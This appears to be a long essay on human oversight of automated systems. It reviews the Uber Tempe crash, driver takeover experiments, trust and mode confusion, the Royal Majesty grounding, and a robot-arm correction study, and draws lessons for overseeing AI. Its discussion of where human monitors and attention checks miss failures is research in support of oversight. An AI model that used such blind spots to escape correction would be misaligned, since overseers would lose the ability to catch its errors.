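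On the night of the crash, the car alerted her to take over once, more than 19 minutes before the impact, and she did so within three seconds. She could evidently respond quickly to an alert, but she got no useful one before the failure that killed Herzberg.

Miles per intervention, like any count of interventions, also improves when operators miss more errors. Under Ren and colleagues' six-second rule, most of the driving that Vasquez did not watch would have counted as good training examples, although Uber could have identified those stretches from its recordings.

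The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of adequate measures against their complacency, and it traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan at the time. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the fact that Herzberg was impaired by drugs and crossed outside a crosswalk.

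I think individual fault and job design both help explain the crash. Vasquez broke a clear rule she knew, and an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash. But Uber already knew that operators used their phones, and it relied on one person's attention after removing the other protections.

A prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability in March 2019 (Meyer, 2019, Fortune), and the company settled with Herzberg's family. But Vasquez, the backup driver, faced a charge of negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

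When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second wait and lowered its maximum test speed to 25 mph. Uber made these changes at the same time, so no one could tell from later results how much the closer supervision helped.

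### Ordinary drivers over several weeks

Cabrall (2019), in *Human Factors of Monitoring Driving Automation*, argues that supervising an automated car is much like a classic vigilance task, and expects this to be a problem for hired test drivers as well as car owners.

In a field study of how drivers' habits develop, Ian Reagan and colleagues from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (an insurer-funded US research body) and the MIT AgeLab lent cars to 20 drivers in Massachusetts for four weeks. Ten had a car with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead. The other ten had a Volvo that could also keep itself centred in its lane. At first, drivers showed about as many signs of disengagement when using the automation as when driving manually. After a month, those using the Volvo's lane centring were more than twice as likely to show such signs as at the start.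 They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

This fits the idea that trust grows with experience. But the study had only ten drivers for each car, and it measured how often drivers took their hands off the wheel, used their phones or were otherwise distracted, not how often they missed hazards. A driver with both hands off the wheel may still be watching the road.

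By contrast, another MIT study found no tricky situations in which drivers using Tesla's Autopilot responded too late. In 2019, Lex Fridman and colleagues analysed about 18,900 occasions on which Autopilot was switched off during everyday driving, many of which they classified as tricky. The drivers may have been unusually careful, and a study of takeovers provides little evidence about problems that drivers never noticed. Tricky situations also came up roughly every ten miles, so these drivers were often reminded that the car needed them. The result is good evidence that people can supervise a car that often needs help, but weaker evidence that they can supervise one that needs help once a year.

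### Overseers in robotaxis

Google had encountered this problem before the Tempe crash. In 2013 it let employees use self-driving prototypes for their commutes, and Wired reports that some typed on their phones or slept while the car drove on the motorway, despite instructions to watch the road. Google stopped the trial within weeks and decided to aim for cars that needed no human supervision.

Waymo, which grew out of that project, now carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo says its cars can request advice from remote staff in unclear situations, such as a blocked lane, but the car keeps driving itself. Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, away from the steering wheel and pedals.

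Remote staff who wait for a car to request help don't have to watch an uneventful road for hours. But this only helps when the car detects a problem. Uber's software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, which was too late to consult remote staff. A person monitoring from the passenger seat could notice such an error independently, but has the same dull task as Vasquez and fewer ways to intervene.

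### The machine as backup

Another option is to let the person drive and have the machine watch for lapses. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) tested this with 91 students in a desktop driving simulator at Delft University of Technology and analysed data from 89 of them.

Each student's drive lasted less than three minutes, during which they repeated numbers from a laptop beside the screen. Some supervised an automated car, with either no hands or one hand on the wheel. Others drove themselves, either unaided or with a backup system that tracked their eyes and took control after they had looked away for about three seconds. In one version, the system took control only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something.

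A fallen tree and a stalled motorcycle appeared on the route. The automated car was programmed to drive straight into both.

| Arrangement | Time classified as distracted | Outcome at the two hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising, hands off the wheel | 76% | No response to 12 of 26 |
| Supervising, one hand on the wheel | 74% | No response to 4 of 26 |
| Driving with a backup | 54% | Collided with 45 of 102 |
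| Driving without automation | 53% | Collided with 0 of 24 |

Cabrall and colleagues emphasise that students who supervised failed to respond to 31% of hazards, while those with a backup failed to notice or try to avoid only 3%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first comes from steering and braking records and the second comes from an experimenter's notes about who seemed to be trying.

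The collisions are more troubling, because students with a backup hit 44% of the hazards, while those who drove with no automation hit none. The researchers attribute 18 of the 45 collisions to malfunctions, and say that in another 19 the student was trying to avoid the hazard but could not regain control. These may be faults of the prototype, but a real backup could fail in the same ways.

The version that used both the road and the driver's eyes was in control 17% of the time, compared with 56% for the version that used eyes alone. When students could see whether the backup was active, they also preferred the first version. The researchers conclude that it reduced unnecessary takeovers without harming safety, but drivers using it hit 33 of 50 hazards, compared with 12 of 52 for the eyes-only version. The eyes-only version slowed the car more often, which may partly explain the difference.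 The researchers also report that the backup significantly reduced time spent off the road, from 7% to 4%, but their p-value of 0.068 is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The study supports the idea that driving keeps people more attentive than supervising does, at least over a few minutes with a distracting task. Students who drove with no automation were just as attentive as those who drove with the backup, so the backup's value would have to come from catching the remaining lapses. This prototype often made it harder for an alert driver to steer around an obstacle.

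## Drivers taking over with and without a warning

In Tempe, Vasquez responded quickly to a takeover alert but missed a hazard for which the car gave no useful alert. Two experiments with ordinary drivers on a test track in Sweden show a similar contrast. In the earlier experiment, the car gave no warning, and more than a quarter of the drivers hit an object they were looking at. In the later one, the car asked drivers to take over several seconds ahead, and they avoided every obstacle. The warning probably explains part of the contrast, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

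They also involved two kinds of automation. In assisted driving, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver remains responsible and must watch the road and step in without being prompted. In automated driving, the driver doesn't oversee the car and may read or play a game until the car issues a takeover request, which it does when it reaches a situation it can't handle.

### From the alert to stable driving

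After a takeover request, a driver has to notice the alert, look up, put their hands on the wheel, work out what is happening, decide what to do, and keep the car under control until the driving is steady again. *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) timed most of these steps. For half an hour, a second driver in the back seat drove 33 people around a track with hidden controls while they used phones, magazines or a tablet. The participants thought the car was driving itself. Then a tone sounded, the display showed "Autopilot ending", and they had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds to take control.

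On average, participants looked at the display after 0.8 seconds, had a hand on the wheel after 2.7 seconds, looked at the road after about three seconds, and switched off the automation after four and a half to five seconds. The order varied between people. All 33 had their hands on the wheel before they switched off the automation, but six switched it off before looking back at the road. One woman had both feet up on the seat and a phone and notebook out when the request came, and needed extra time to put everything away.

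Cameras can record a driver's hands and eyes but not their decisions, so researchers have to infer when the driver has understood the situation. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes tests on public roads, reports that drivers looked at the road less than manual drivers do for up to 15 seconds after a request to take over. Drivers can regain control of the car sooner. In a study on German motorways by Naujoks and colleagues, all drivers had steadied their driving within five seconds of taking over. A person can hold a lane on a quiet road while still glancing at the instruments, so someone who has been steering steadily for several seconds may not yet be watching the road as a manual driver would.

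### Takeover time and time budget

Takeover time is how long the driver takes to resume control after the car's request. The time budget is how long the car would take, at its current speed, to reach the hazard or the limit of what it can handle. If the budget is 9 seconds and the driver needs 4.4 seconds to take over, the driver has 4.6 seconds left to deal with the hazard.

Researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. Some count it as complete when the driver's hands touch the wheel, some when the driver presses a button, and some at the first deliberate steering or braking. In the experiment above, the takeover time is 2.7 seconds by the first definition and 4.4 seconds or more by the second. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, uses the third definition because it comes closest to conscious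 control.

The main pooled estimate of average takeover time is 2.72 seconds, from Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most of this research used driving simulators, which may exaggerate the delay. In tests by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers took 1.4 seconds longer to take over in a simulator than on the road.

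Liang and colleagues list 23 factors that affect takeover time. Drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when they are doing something else, especially something mentally demanding. Traffic also affects takeover time. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. The evidence on age is mixed. One study found that older drivers were slower, but another found no difference.

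The evidence is also mixed on whether drivers take over less well after longer periods of automation. Two simulator studies found worse takeovers after 50 or 60 minutes than after shorter periods, while another found little difference between about 5 and 20 minutes. Fatigue could explain an effect, but drivers also forget the procedure or become absorbed in a game.

The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give, because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. In a study of older drivers who were reading when the takeover request came, the mean takeover time was 4.33 seconds and the standard deviation was 1.84. If the times followed a lognormal distribution, a common choice for such data, about one driver in twelve would need more than seven seconds, the time that many experiments give distracted drivers. The situation was not urgent, so these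 drivers might have been quicker with a hazard in front of them.

Researchers recommend budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues subtracted the measured takeover times from these recommendations and found an average margin of six seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. But the recommendations are based on different standards. One study chose ten seconds as safe and efficient, while older people in another preferred 45 seconds over 15.

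According to the review, takeovers improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, but get worse again if it becomes too long. A driver who gets a request long before any hazard is visible may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. As a rough estimate from the figures above, the review suggests that the best margin may be two to three times the takeover time. It recommends that cars predict each driver's takeover time and set the budget accordingly, but nobody has yet shown that such predictions are reliable across drivers and situations.

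### Why a fast takeover can be a poor one

In a simulator study by Gold and colleagues, drivers took over faster when they had less time, but they drove worse. The average takeover time was 2.10 seconds when drivers had five seconds to respond and 2.89 seconds when they had seven. The hurried drivers' responses included late steering, leaving the lane, and acceleration forces two to three times as high as in manual driving, so Gold and colleagues recommended allowing at least seven seconds. A developer who judged oversight by response time alone would have preferred the five-second condition, despite the worse driving.

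The Swedish experiment shows something similar when drivers have more time to take over. Pipkorn and colleagues gave 17 of their 33 participants nine seconds and the other 16 18 seconds. The earlier request barely changed how soon people switched off the automation (5.0 seconds on average, against 4.4), and the difference could easily be chance. But the drivers with less time swerved harder as they passed the obstacle, with a peak sideways acceleration that averaged 2.5 m/s², compared with 1.5 m/s² for those with more time. They also stopped looking away from the road only about three seconds before reaching the obstacle, while the 18-second group did so almost nine seconds before.

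An earlier review found that each extra second of budget adds about 0.27 seconds to the takeover time. By that rule of thumb, nine extra seconds should have added about 2.4 seconds here, but they added about 0.6, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 1.8. The earlier studies mostly used short budgets. When time is short, drivers who get a little more of it may use it to look around before touching anything. With nine seconds or more, and a separate button to press, most people may take over at their own pace.

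A slow takeover can also make later driving look worse than it is. In most simulator studies, the takeover request comes at the moment the hazard appears. A manual driver can respond at once, but a driver coming out of automation must first find the wheel and pedals. Part of the delay attributed to poor awareness may therefore be the time needed to move hands and feet. Experimenters can separate these two causes by issuing the request early enough for drivers to be ready when the hazard appears, as in the Swedish experiments.

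### Crashing while looking at the obstacle

The driver of an assisted car may get no request to take over. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments on this case, in which 106 drivers each supervised a highly reliable car for 30 minutes before meeting a hazard. The crash figures cover the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyses the recordings of these 76 drivers step by step.

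The participants followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat again simulated the automation. Towards the end of the drive, a garbage bag or an inflatable car lay in the lane. It came into view about 11 seconds ahead as the road passed over a crest, and disappeared behind the car in front about three seconds later. The car in front then changed lanes, revealing the object about three seconds, or 60 metres, ahead. The participant's car did not brake, steer or give any warning.

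The researchers had tried to prepare participants for this by telling them all to supervise continuously and to intervene whenever necessary, and by giving objects in the lane as an example of something the system could not handle. Sixty of the 76 heard these instructions in classroom training, and the rest read them. During the drive, anyone who looked away too long or too often got a reminder to watch the road. Thirty participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and got a reminder if they let go for five seconds.

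The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel. But 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it. Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed about as often as the others (9 of 30, compared with 12 of 46) and did not steer significantly earlier. With so few crashes, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, and keeping hands on the wheel might help more in other situations, such as when the car steers the wrong way.

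About a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked. In interviews after the drive, 95% said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch. The drivers knew the assistance was on but were wrong about what it would do, which is different from being wrong about which mode the car was in.

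*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, also found that supervising delays action. People made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and with less time left before a collision, when they supervised a hands-off system than when they drove manually. Most manual drivers had responded to the hazards in advance.

### What trust explains

After the hazard, each driver rated on a seven-point scale how much they had trusted the automation to handle it. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 with high trust. None of the 26 with low trust or the four in between crashed.

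In the step-by-step analysis, drivers with high and low trust first showed surprise at about the same point, 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, when they had just glimpsed it over the crest. But those with low trust began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and those with high trust only 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in that extra 0.8 seconds. This suggests that many drivers with high trust noticed something was wrong and then waited for the car to deal with it.

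Pipkorn and colleagues explain the wait with a theory called predictive processing, in which the brain predicts sensory input and acts when the prediction fails. As an obstacle approaches, it grows larger in the driver's view. A driver who expects to steer around it acts as soon as it grows faster than expected, while one who expects the car to brake can tolerate more growth before concluding that the car won't. This theory fits the delays, but so would a simpler explanation, that people give a competent partner a moment to act.

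Trust is not a complete explanation either. The 25 high-trust drivers who avoided the object began to steer only slightly later than low-trust drivers, so the delay in the high-trust group comes largely from those who crashed. Of those who avoided the object, 74% also said that they had expected the car to act or had been unsure. The high-trust drivers who crashed seem to have shown surprise later than those who did not, although this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

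The trust ratings are also hard to interpret because drivers gave them after they had either crashed or avoided crashing. A driver who has just hit a garbage bag has a reason to say that the car should have dealt with it. The researchers therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not as proof that trust caused the crashes.

It is also easy to judge this inaction too harshly, because a hazard the car will handle can at first look the same to the driver as one it won't. In another study with a hidden driver, *Do you trust me?* (2023), most participants did not intervene when the car itself swerved around a suddenly revealed hazard, even though they had spent only a couple of hours with it on public roads. Waiting was harmless there because the car acted.

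Experiencing a failure might correct the expectation, but perhaps not for long. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) exposed people to a failure in a driving simulator. Their trust fell at once and then fully recovered, and their monitoring rose when the failure began and fell again when it ended. Manzey and colleagues had found that a visible failure changes behaviour more than a run of successes does, but the simulator result suggests that the change may have to be renewed.

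### How much of the difference comes from the warning

*Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) reports a test-track experiment in which 17 drivers played a game on a tablet while the car drove, then received a takeover request before a stretch of simulated roadworks marked with cones. All of them switched off the automation well before the cones, and nobody crashed. They began to steer slightly earlier than they had when driving manually, but then drove a little faster and accelerated a little harder.

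The drivers mainly had trouble with the buttons. After 14 minutes of automation, four of the 17 failed at the first attempt because they clicked the buttons instead of holding them down. None did so after 4.5 minutes. These failed attempts explain most of the half-second difference in average takeover time between the two periods, so the difference is only weak evidence that longer automation made people less alert.

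The contrast between these 17 successes and the 21 crashes doesn't show that the warning made the difference, because the two experiments also differed in other ways. The drivers who were warned had already been through the cones twice by hand, once for practice, so they knew what was coming. The cones called for careful steering, not a sudden swerve. The automation had run for at most 14 minutes, compared with 30 in the experiment with the crashes. The sample is also small. Even with a true crash risk of 16%, there would be about a one in twenty chance of no crashes among 17 drivers. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020), a thesis that compares the two experiments, acknowledges that the type of event, how much drivers expected it, the kind of automation and the warning all differed.

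The later experiment with nine-second and 18-second requests removes several of these differences. It used the same track, the same half hour of automation, and the same manoeuvre by the car in front to reveal an inflatable car. It also included 15 drivers who received no request and steered for themselves while adaptive cruise control managed the speed.

| Drivers | Before the hazard | Warning | Hazard | Crashed |
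|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | Supervised for 30 minutes | None | Unexpected bag or inflatable car | 21 |
| 17 | Played a game for 4.5 or 14 minutes | 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone | Familiar cones | 0 |
| 33 | Free to do other things for 30 minutes | 9 or 18 seconds before the object | Unexpected inflatable car | 0 |
| 15 | Steered for 30 minutes with cruise control | None | Unexpected inflatable car | 0 |

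The fairest comparison is with the 30 supervising drivers who had also met the inflatable car. Eight of them crashed, while none of the 33 drivers who received a request did. If the eight crashes had fallen at random among these 63 drivers, the chance of all eight being in the unwarned group would be about 0.15%. Familiarity with the hazard and a shorter drive might explain the result with the cones, but they can't explain this one.

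However, the 15 drivers who steered for themselves had no warning and didn't crash either. By the same calculation, chance alone would produce that result about 3% of the time. So a warning seems unnecessary if the person is already driving. All 15 said they had seen the object before the car in front moved aside.

Both the warned drivers and the cruise-control drivers were steering when the object came into full view. The request announced that the automation was ending but did not mention an object, and after the handover a voice told the participant to drive the car. The drivers still had to see the obstacle and work out how to avoid it, but they had no reason to wait for the car to steer. This suggests that the request helped largely by making it clear who was responsible, and not only by making drivers more alert.

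The experiments can't separate these effects, because the request drew drivers' attention, gave them time to prepare and transferred control all at once. A fairer test would add a condition in which a chime alerts supervising drivers at the moment the request would have come, but the assistance stays on. If they still crashed, the transfer of control would matter most. The test would also randomly assign drivers to all conditions within one experiment, because the crashes and the successes come from different studies with different instructions. For example, the warned drivers knew from the start that a request could come at any time.

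### Failures that the system does not announce

Even if the warning fully explained the difference, a car can warn only of problems it detects, as the Tempe crash showed. In the experiments, the researchers knew where the obstacle was and triggered the takeover request at the right moment. A United Nations regulation for low-speed automated driving required the car to wait at least ten seconds after a request before starting its own emergency procedure. Pipkorn points out that this assumes the car can detect a hazard more than ten seconds ahead.

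Real cars sometimes fail to warn the driver. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes a December 2022 crash in which a car with driver assistance approached roadworks on an urban expressway late in the evening. Streetlights lit the road, and the site had cones, signs and an engineering vehicle with its tail lights on. The car gave no warning, braked and steered only when it was close, and hit the engineering vehicle. The paper blames both the missing warning and the driver's over-reliance on the system. The hazard resembled the cones that all 17 drivers in the Swedish experiment had passed safely after a request to take over.

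For AI oversight in general, this means that a single catch rate can hide two very different ones. Let *a* be the share of failures that a system announces. The overall catch rate is then

*a* × (catch rate for announced failures) + (1 − *a*) × (catch rate for unannounced failures).

Suppose that people catch every failure the system announces and 72% of those it doesn't, which is the share of the 76 supervising drivers who avoided the object. If the system announces 90% of its failures, people would catch about 97% of them overall. A developer who tested overseers only on cases where the system asked for help would measure a catch rate of 100% and learn nothing about the remaining tenth of failures, where an independent overseer is most needed because the system has not recognised the problem. Overseers who are used to being asked might also take the lack of a request as a sign that all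 is well, which would lower the 72%. The driving experiments did not test this.

The crashes also show the limits of monitoring an overseer's attention. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road in the two seconds before the object, so a camera that measured only gaze in those seconds could not have been used to predict who would crash. The same would apply to software that records whether a reviewer has a document open or is scrolling through it. Such a record can show that a reviewer was absent, but not whether one who was present understood the need to act.

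A longer record may be more useful. Tivesten and colleagues examined the half hour before the hazard and found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road during that time. Drivers who responded slowly to the reminders were also more likely to crash. To judge how well these patterns predict a crash, one would need to know how common they were among drivers who avoided the object. But they suggest that a developer who wants to know whether a person was ready to intervene should look at how that person behaved before anything went wrong.

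## Mistakes about who is in control

The Swedish drivers who hit an object in their lane knew that the driver assistance was on, but most had wrongly expected it to act. Overseers can also have a false belief about which functions they or the machine currently control, which is called mode confusion. It can cause even an attentive overseer to fail, and it can introduce errors into the records that a developer uses to train the next version.

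### Losing track of the autopilot

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds and which tasks it takes on. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) studied the flight management system, which can fly an airliner along a programmed route from takeoff to landing. Pilots had at least five ways to change altitude, each with a different level of automation.

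In a simple device such as a word processor, a mode causes trouble only when the user acts as if the device were in a different mode. A flight management system can also change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. A pilot who has lost track of the mode can therefore cause an accident by doing nothing.

Sometimes people don't know which mode an automated system is in. Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission that included an aborted takeoff. Thirteen did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines' thrust, so they did not switch it off.

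People may also misunderstand what a mode does or how to use it. Some pilots entered a new target for the flight path, which a human co-pilot would have understood as an instruction, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. They had not activated a mode that would act on the target.

Third, people may miss a change of mode. In Sarter and Woods's account of a 1990 crash at Bangalore, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Because of the timing, the selection also activated a mode that set the engines to idle and ignored the programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

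Only four of 20 pilots in the simulator handled the automation entirely correctly during the aborted takeoff, and one of them said he was just trying to follow standard procedure. Sarter and Woods designed the mission to test pilots' mode awareness, so these figures don't measure how often confusion occurs on ordinary flights. They attributed the problems to gaps in pilots' understanding and to displays that made it hard to see what the automation was doing.

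### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board were injured, but the accident cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the position error to a change of mode that the officers missed for about 34 hours.

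The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June. An autopilot steered it along a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The estimate did not allow for the wind and sea, which slowly pushed the ship west.

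The receiver chirped for one second and displayed "DR", but it was in the chart room, behind the officers' console. It could have triggered a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check for that mark. Because the receiver still labelled its positions as GPS, the autopilot accepted them.

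The autopilot had its own alarm, which sounded if the GPS position was more than 200 metres from the autopilot's dead-reckoning estimate. But once the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning too, both estimates relied on the same compass and speed readings. They were almost identical, so the alarm never sounded.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took that position from the same receiver. The ship also had Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system. The chief officer testified that he had compared the positions from the two systems that afternoon and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the ship's actual position, which must already have been many miles off course. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

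By evening the ship was nearing land, and the officers had evidence that did not depend on GPS.

| Time on 10 June | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 to 19:20 | A buoy appears on radar where the officers expect one, but it is probably a different buoy, far to the west | The chief officer can't see it in the sun's glare and assumes it is the right one |
| From 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light, then high red lights | The second officer acknowledges the reports but does nothing |
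| About 21:45 | The next buoy has not appeared | The second officer tells the captain he has seen it |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledges the report but does nothing |
| 22:20 | The ship suddenly veers | The second officer switches to manual steering |
| 22:25 | The ship runs aground | |

The second officer later explained that he had reported the missing buoy as seen because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". A depth alarm might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but the crew had left it on its harbour setting.

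The NTSB suggested that the officers may have thought they did not need a second source of positions because GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. This is plausible, but the second officer, who ignored the most evidence, had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier. He had not used that receiver for years, though he could have picked up the habit of relying on it from colleagues.

The crew had also seen the mode change before. The GPS signal had sometimes become unreliable for a few minutes, and the letters "DR" had appeared, usually along with the autopilot's loud alarm. The officers may have learned to ignore the letters and wait for the alarm. If so, those brief, obvious changes made them less likely to notice when a quiet one lasted.

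### Drivers who think the car is steering

Within minutes, drivers can become confused about whether automation is on. In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues filmed 12 people who each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about 40 minutes on public roads in England. They found five cases of mode confusion among four drivers, who all thought Autopilot was on when it was off.

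One driver held both hands just off the wheel to see whether the car would take an exit by itself. A slight turn of the wheel had already switched Autopilot off, so nobody was steering. When the car did not take the exit, the driver took hold of the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it." Other drivers had failed to switch Autopilot on properly or had misunderstood the display.

Five cases in about eight hours of driving is a high rate. But the researchers prompted drivers to hand over and resume control at certain points, so drivers had more chances to become confused than they would on an ordinary journey.

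Wilson and colleagues observed 21 drivers on a public highway, in a study described by Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* Some drivers switched the automation off by accident and thought it was still on. Drivers often learned of a change in the automation from the car's speed, for example when it failed to slow down, rather than from the display. Adding a sound did not reliably solve the problem.

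Kim and colleagues studied a car that offered both assisted and automated driving. Sixteen people drove it on a highway in Gothenburg for about 45 minutes, while a hidden driver in the back seat simulated the automated mode. After their first takeover request, three drivers were unsure which mode they were in. Two of them had expected the car to return to assisted driving, but it had returned to manual. A driver who expects help with steering may not steer, which could be dangerous.

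Other behaviour is harder to interpret. Five drivers took their hands off the wheel a total of 11 times during assisted driving, although they were supposed to keep them on it. Some may have thought the car was in automated mode, but in two cases the driver seemed to be testing what the car would do.

In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) analysed what appear to be the same drives and counted 25 cases of mode confusion among eight of the 16 drivers. The count includes harmless cases in which drivers needlessly kept their hands on the wheel in automated mode. They attributed 24 of the cases to confusion about what each kind of automation was for. Each driver used two displays, one of which the researchers had designed to clarify the driver's responsibilities. There were 15 cases with that display and ten with the other, so the redesign did not solve the problem.

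Having several kinds of automation may add to the confusion. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues in which drivers made more mode errors when a car alternated between assisted and automated driving than when it offered only assisted driving.

In an online survey reported in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, by Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, drivers of cars with assisted driving mostly agreed that they always knew when it was on, with an average rating of 4.42 out of 5. They probably had more practice than people in a 45-minute test, but they couldn't have reported confusion they never noticed.

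### How much depends on reliability

Reliability can make mode confusion worse by giving people less practice. Sarter and Woods argue that well-engineered automation handles routine situations well, so problems appear mainly in complicated situations that each pilot rarely meets. Similarly, a car that hands back control once a year gives its driver almost no practice at recognising the change.

But confusion also occurs when mode changes are frequent, as in the Gothenburg study, where drivers had several handovers in each direction. And a poor display can mislead people whatever the machine's error rate. The NTSB gives the example of a 1992 Airbus A320 crash near Strasbourg. The pilots meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, which looked almost identical on the display. A less reliable autopilot might have made the pilots check more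 often, but it would not have made the settings easier to tell apart.

The error rate is also different from the frequency of mode changes. A car could drive almost perfectly and still hand back control every few minutes because its automation works only on certain roads. None of these studies varied how often the mode changed while keeping the display and the error rate the same, which researchers would have to do to measure the effect of rare changes.

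### When a training log names the wrong controller

Mode confusion also matters when a system learns from takeovers. Such a system typically copies the person's actions as expert examples and treats its own actions differently, so it depends on an accurate record of who was in control at each moment. If the record is wrong, the system may copy its own mistake as an expert action or treat a person's action as its own.

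Suppose a car drifts towards a parked van while its log records ten frames a second. To take control, the driver must hold down a button for 0.6 seconds. The driver then steers away for 2.4 seconds. If frames are labelled as human driving from the moment the driver presses the button, 30 frames get that label, but the software is still steering towards the van in the first six. A fifth of the "expert" data therefore trains the system to make the mistake that the driver was correcting.

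Now suppose the driver nudges the wheel to avoid the van, but too gently to switch the automation off. The log records the manoeuvre as the software's. Under Ren and colleagues' six-second rule, the system would learn from it as an example of its own successful driving. Copying a good manoeuvre does little harm, but the developer misses the driver's correction and overestimates how well the car drives itself.

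A label can also be accurate but misleading. When the Tesla driver's hands hovered over the wheel, the car was in manual mode, so a log would correctly have listed the driver as the controller. But a system that copied those seconds would be imitating a car that nobody was steering. Likewise, a programmer who misunderstands a coding agent's permission settings may appear to have accepted changes they never saw.

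The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver created a similar problem when it labelled its estimates as GPS positions. Investigators could date the failure because an automatic log on board recorded courses alternating between 197° and 0°, while a separate course recorder showed the ship's true heading of about 336°.

For each handover, a training log should record:

- when the handover began and when control actually changed, with separate times for steering and speed
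- what started it, such as a button, a pedal, a turn of the wheel or the software
- the modes before and after, what the display showed, and whether the person acknowledged the change
- the commands from the person and from the software throughout, and the command that the machine carried out

The commands are especially important because a developer can use them to correct a wrong label later. If the commands don't show who was in control, the developer can leave those frames out of training. But this can discard useful data, because the frames around a handover often contain both the machine's mistake and the start of the person's correction.

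## How people corrected a competent and an incompetent robot

In 2025 Shuangge Wang and colleagues at Yale University reported that people who supervised a fairly competent robot arm missed fewer of its failures than people who supervised an incompetent one. They also corrected the competent arm more often when nothing was wrong. Most of the other evidence so far suggests that people oversee a reliable machine less well than an unreliable one, or at least no better. The Yale study is the most direct experimental evidence against a simple decline in oversight, but some of its published figures contradict each other in a way that could reverse the finding about misses.

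### Sixty people and a robot arm

Each of the 60 participants watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put a block into a hole of the matching shape and the right colour. They could push the arm off course at any time. When they let go, it planned a new path from where they left it.

In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) planned the robot's movements in advance. If left alone, the robot would succeed in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. In the other trials, it headed for a hole of the wrong colour or slightly missed the right one. The robot did not learn from corrections and everyone received the full bonus, but participants thought that the robot was learning and that their bonus depended on how many trials succeeded.

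The experiment also varied how the arm moved. Predictable motion took an efficient path. Legible motion made it clear early which hole the robot was heading for, even if this meant a detour, and illegible motion made the destination hard to guess. To score legibility, the researchers estimated at each moment how likely the true goal would seem to someone who had watched the path so far, then averaged these estimates, giving more weight to the early ones. Two levels of competence and three kinds of motion gave six groups of ten people.

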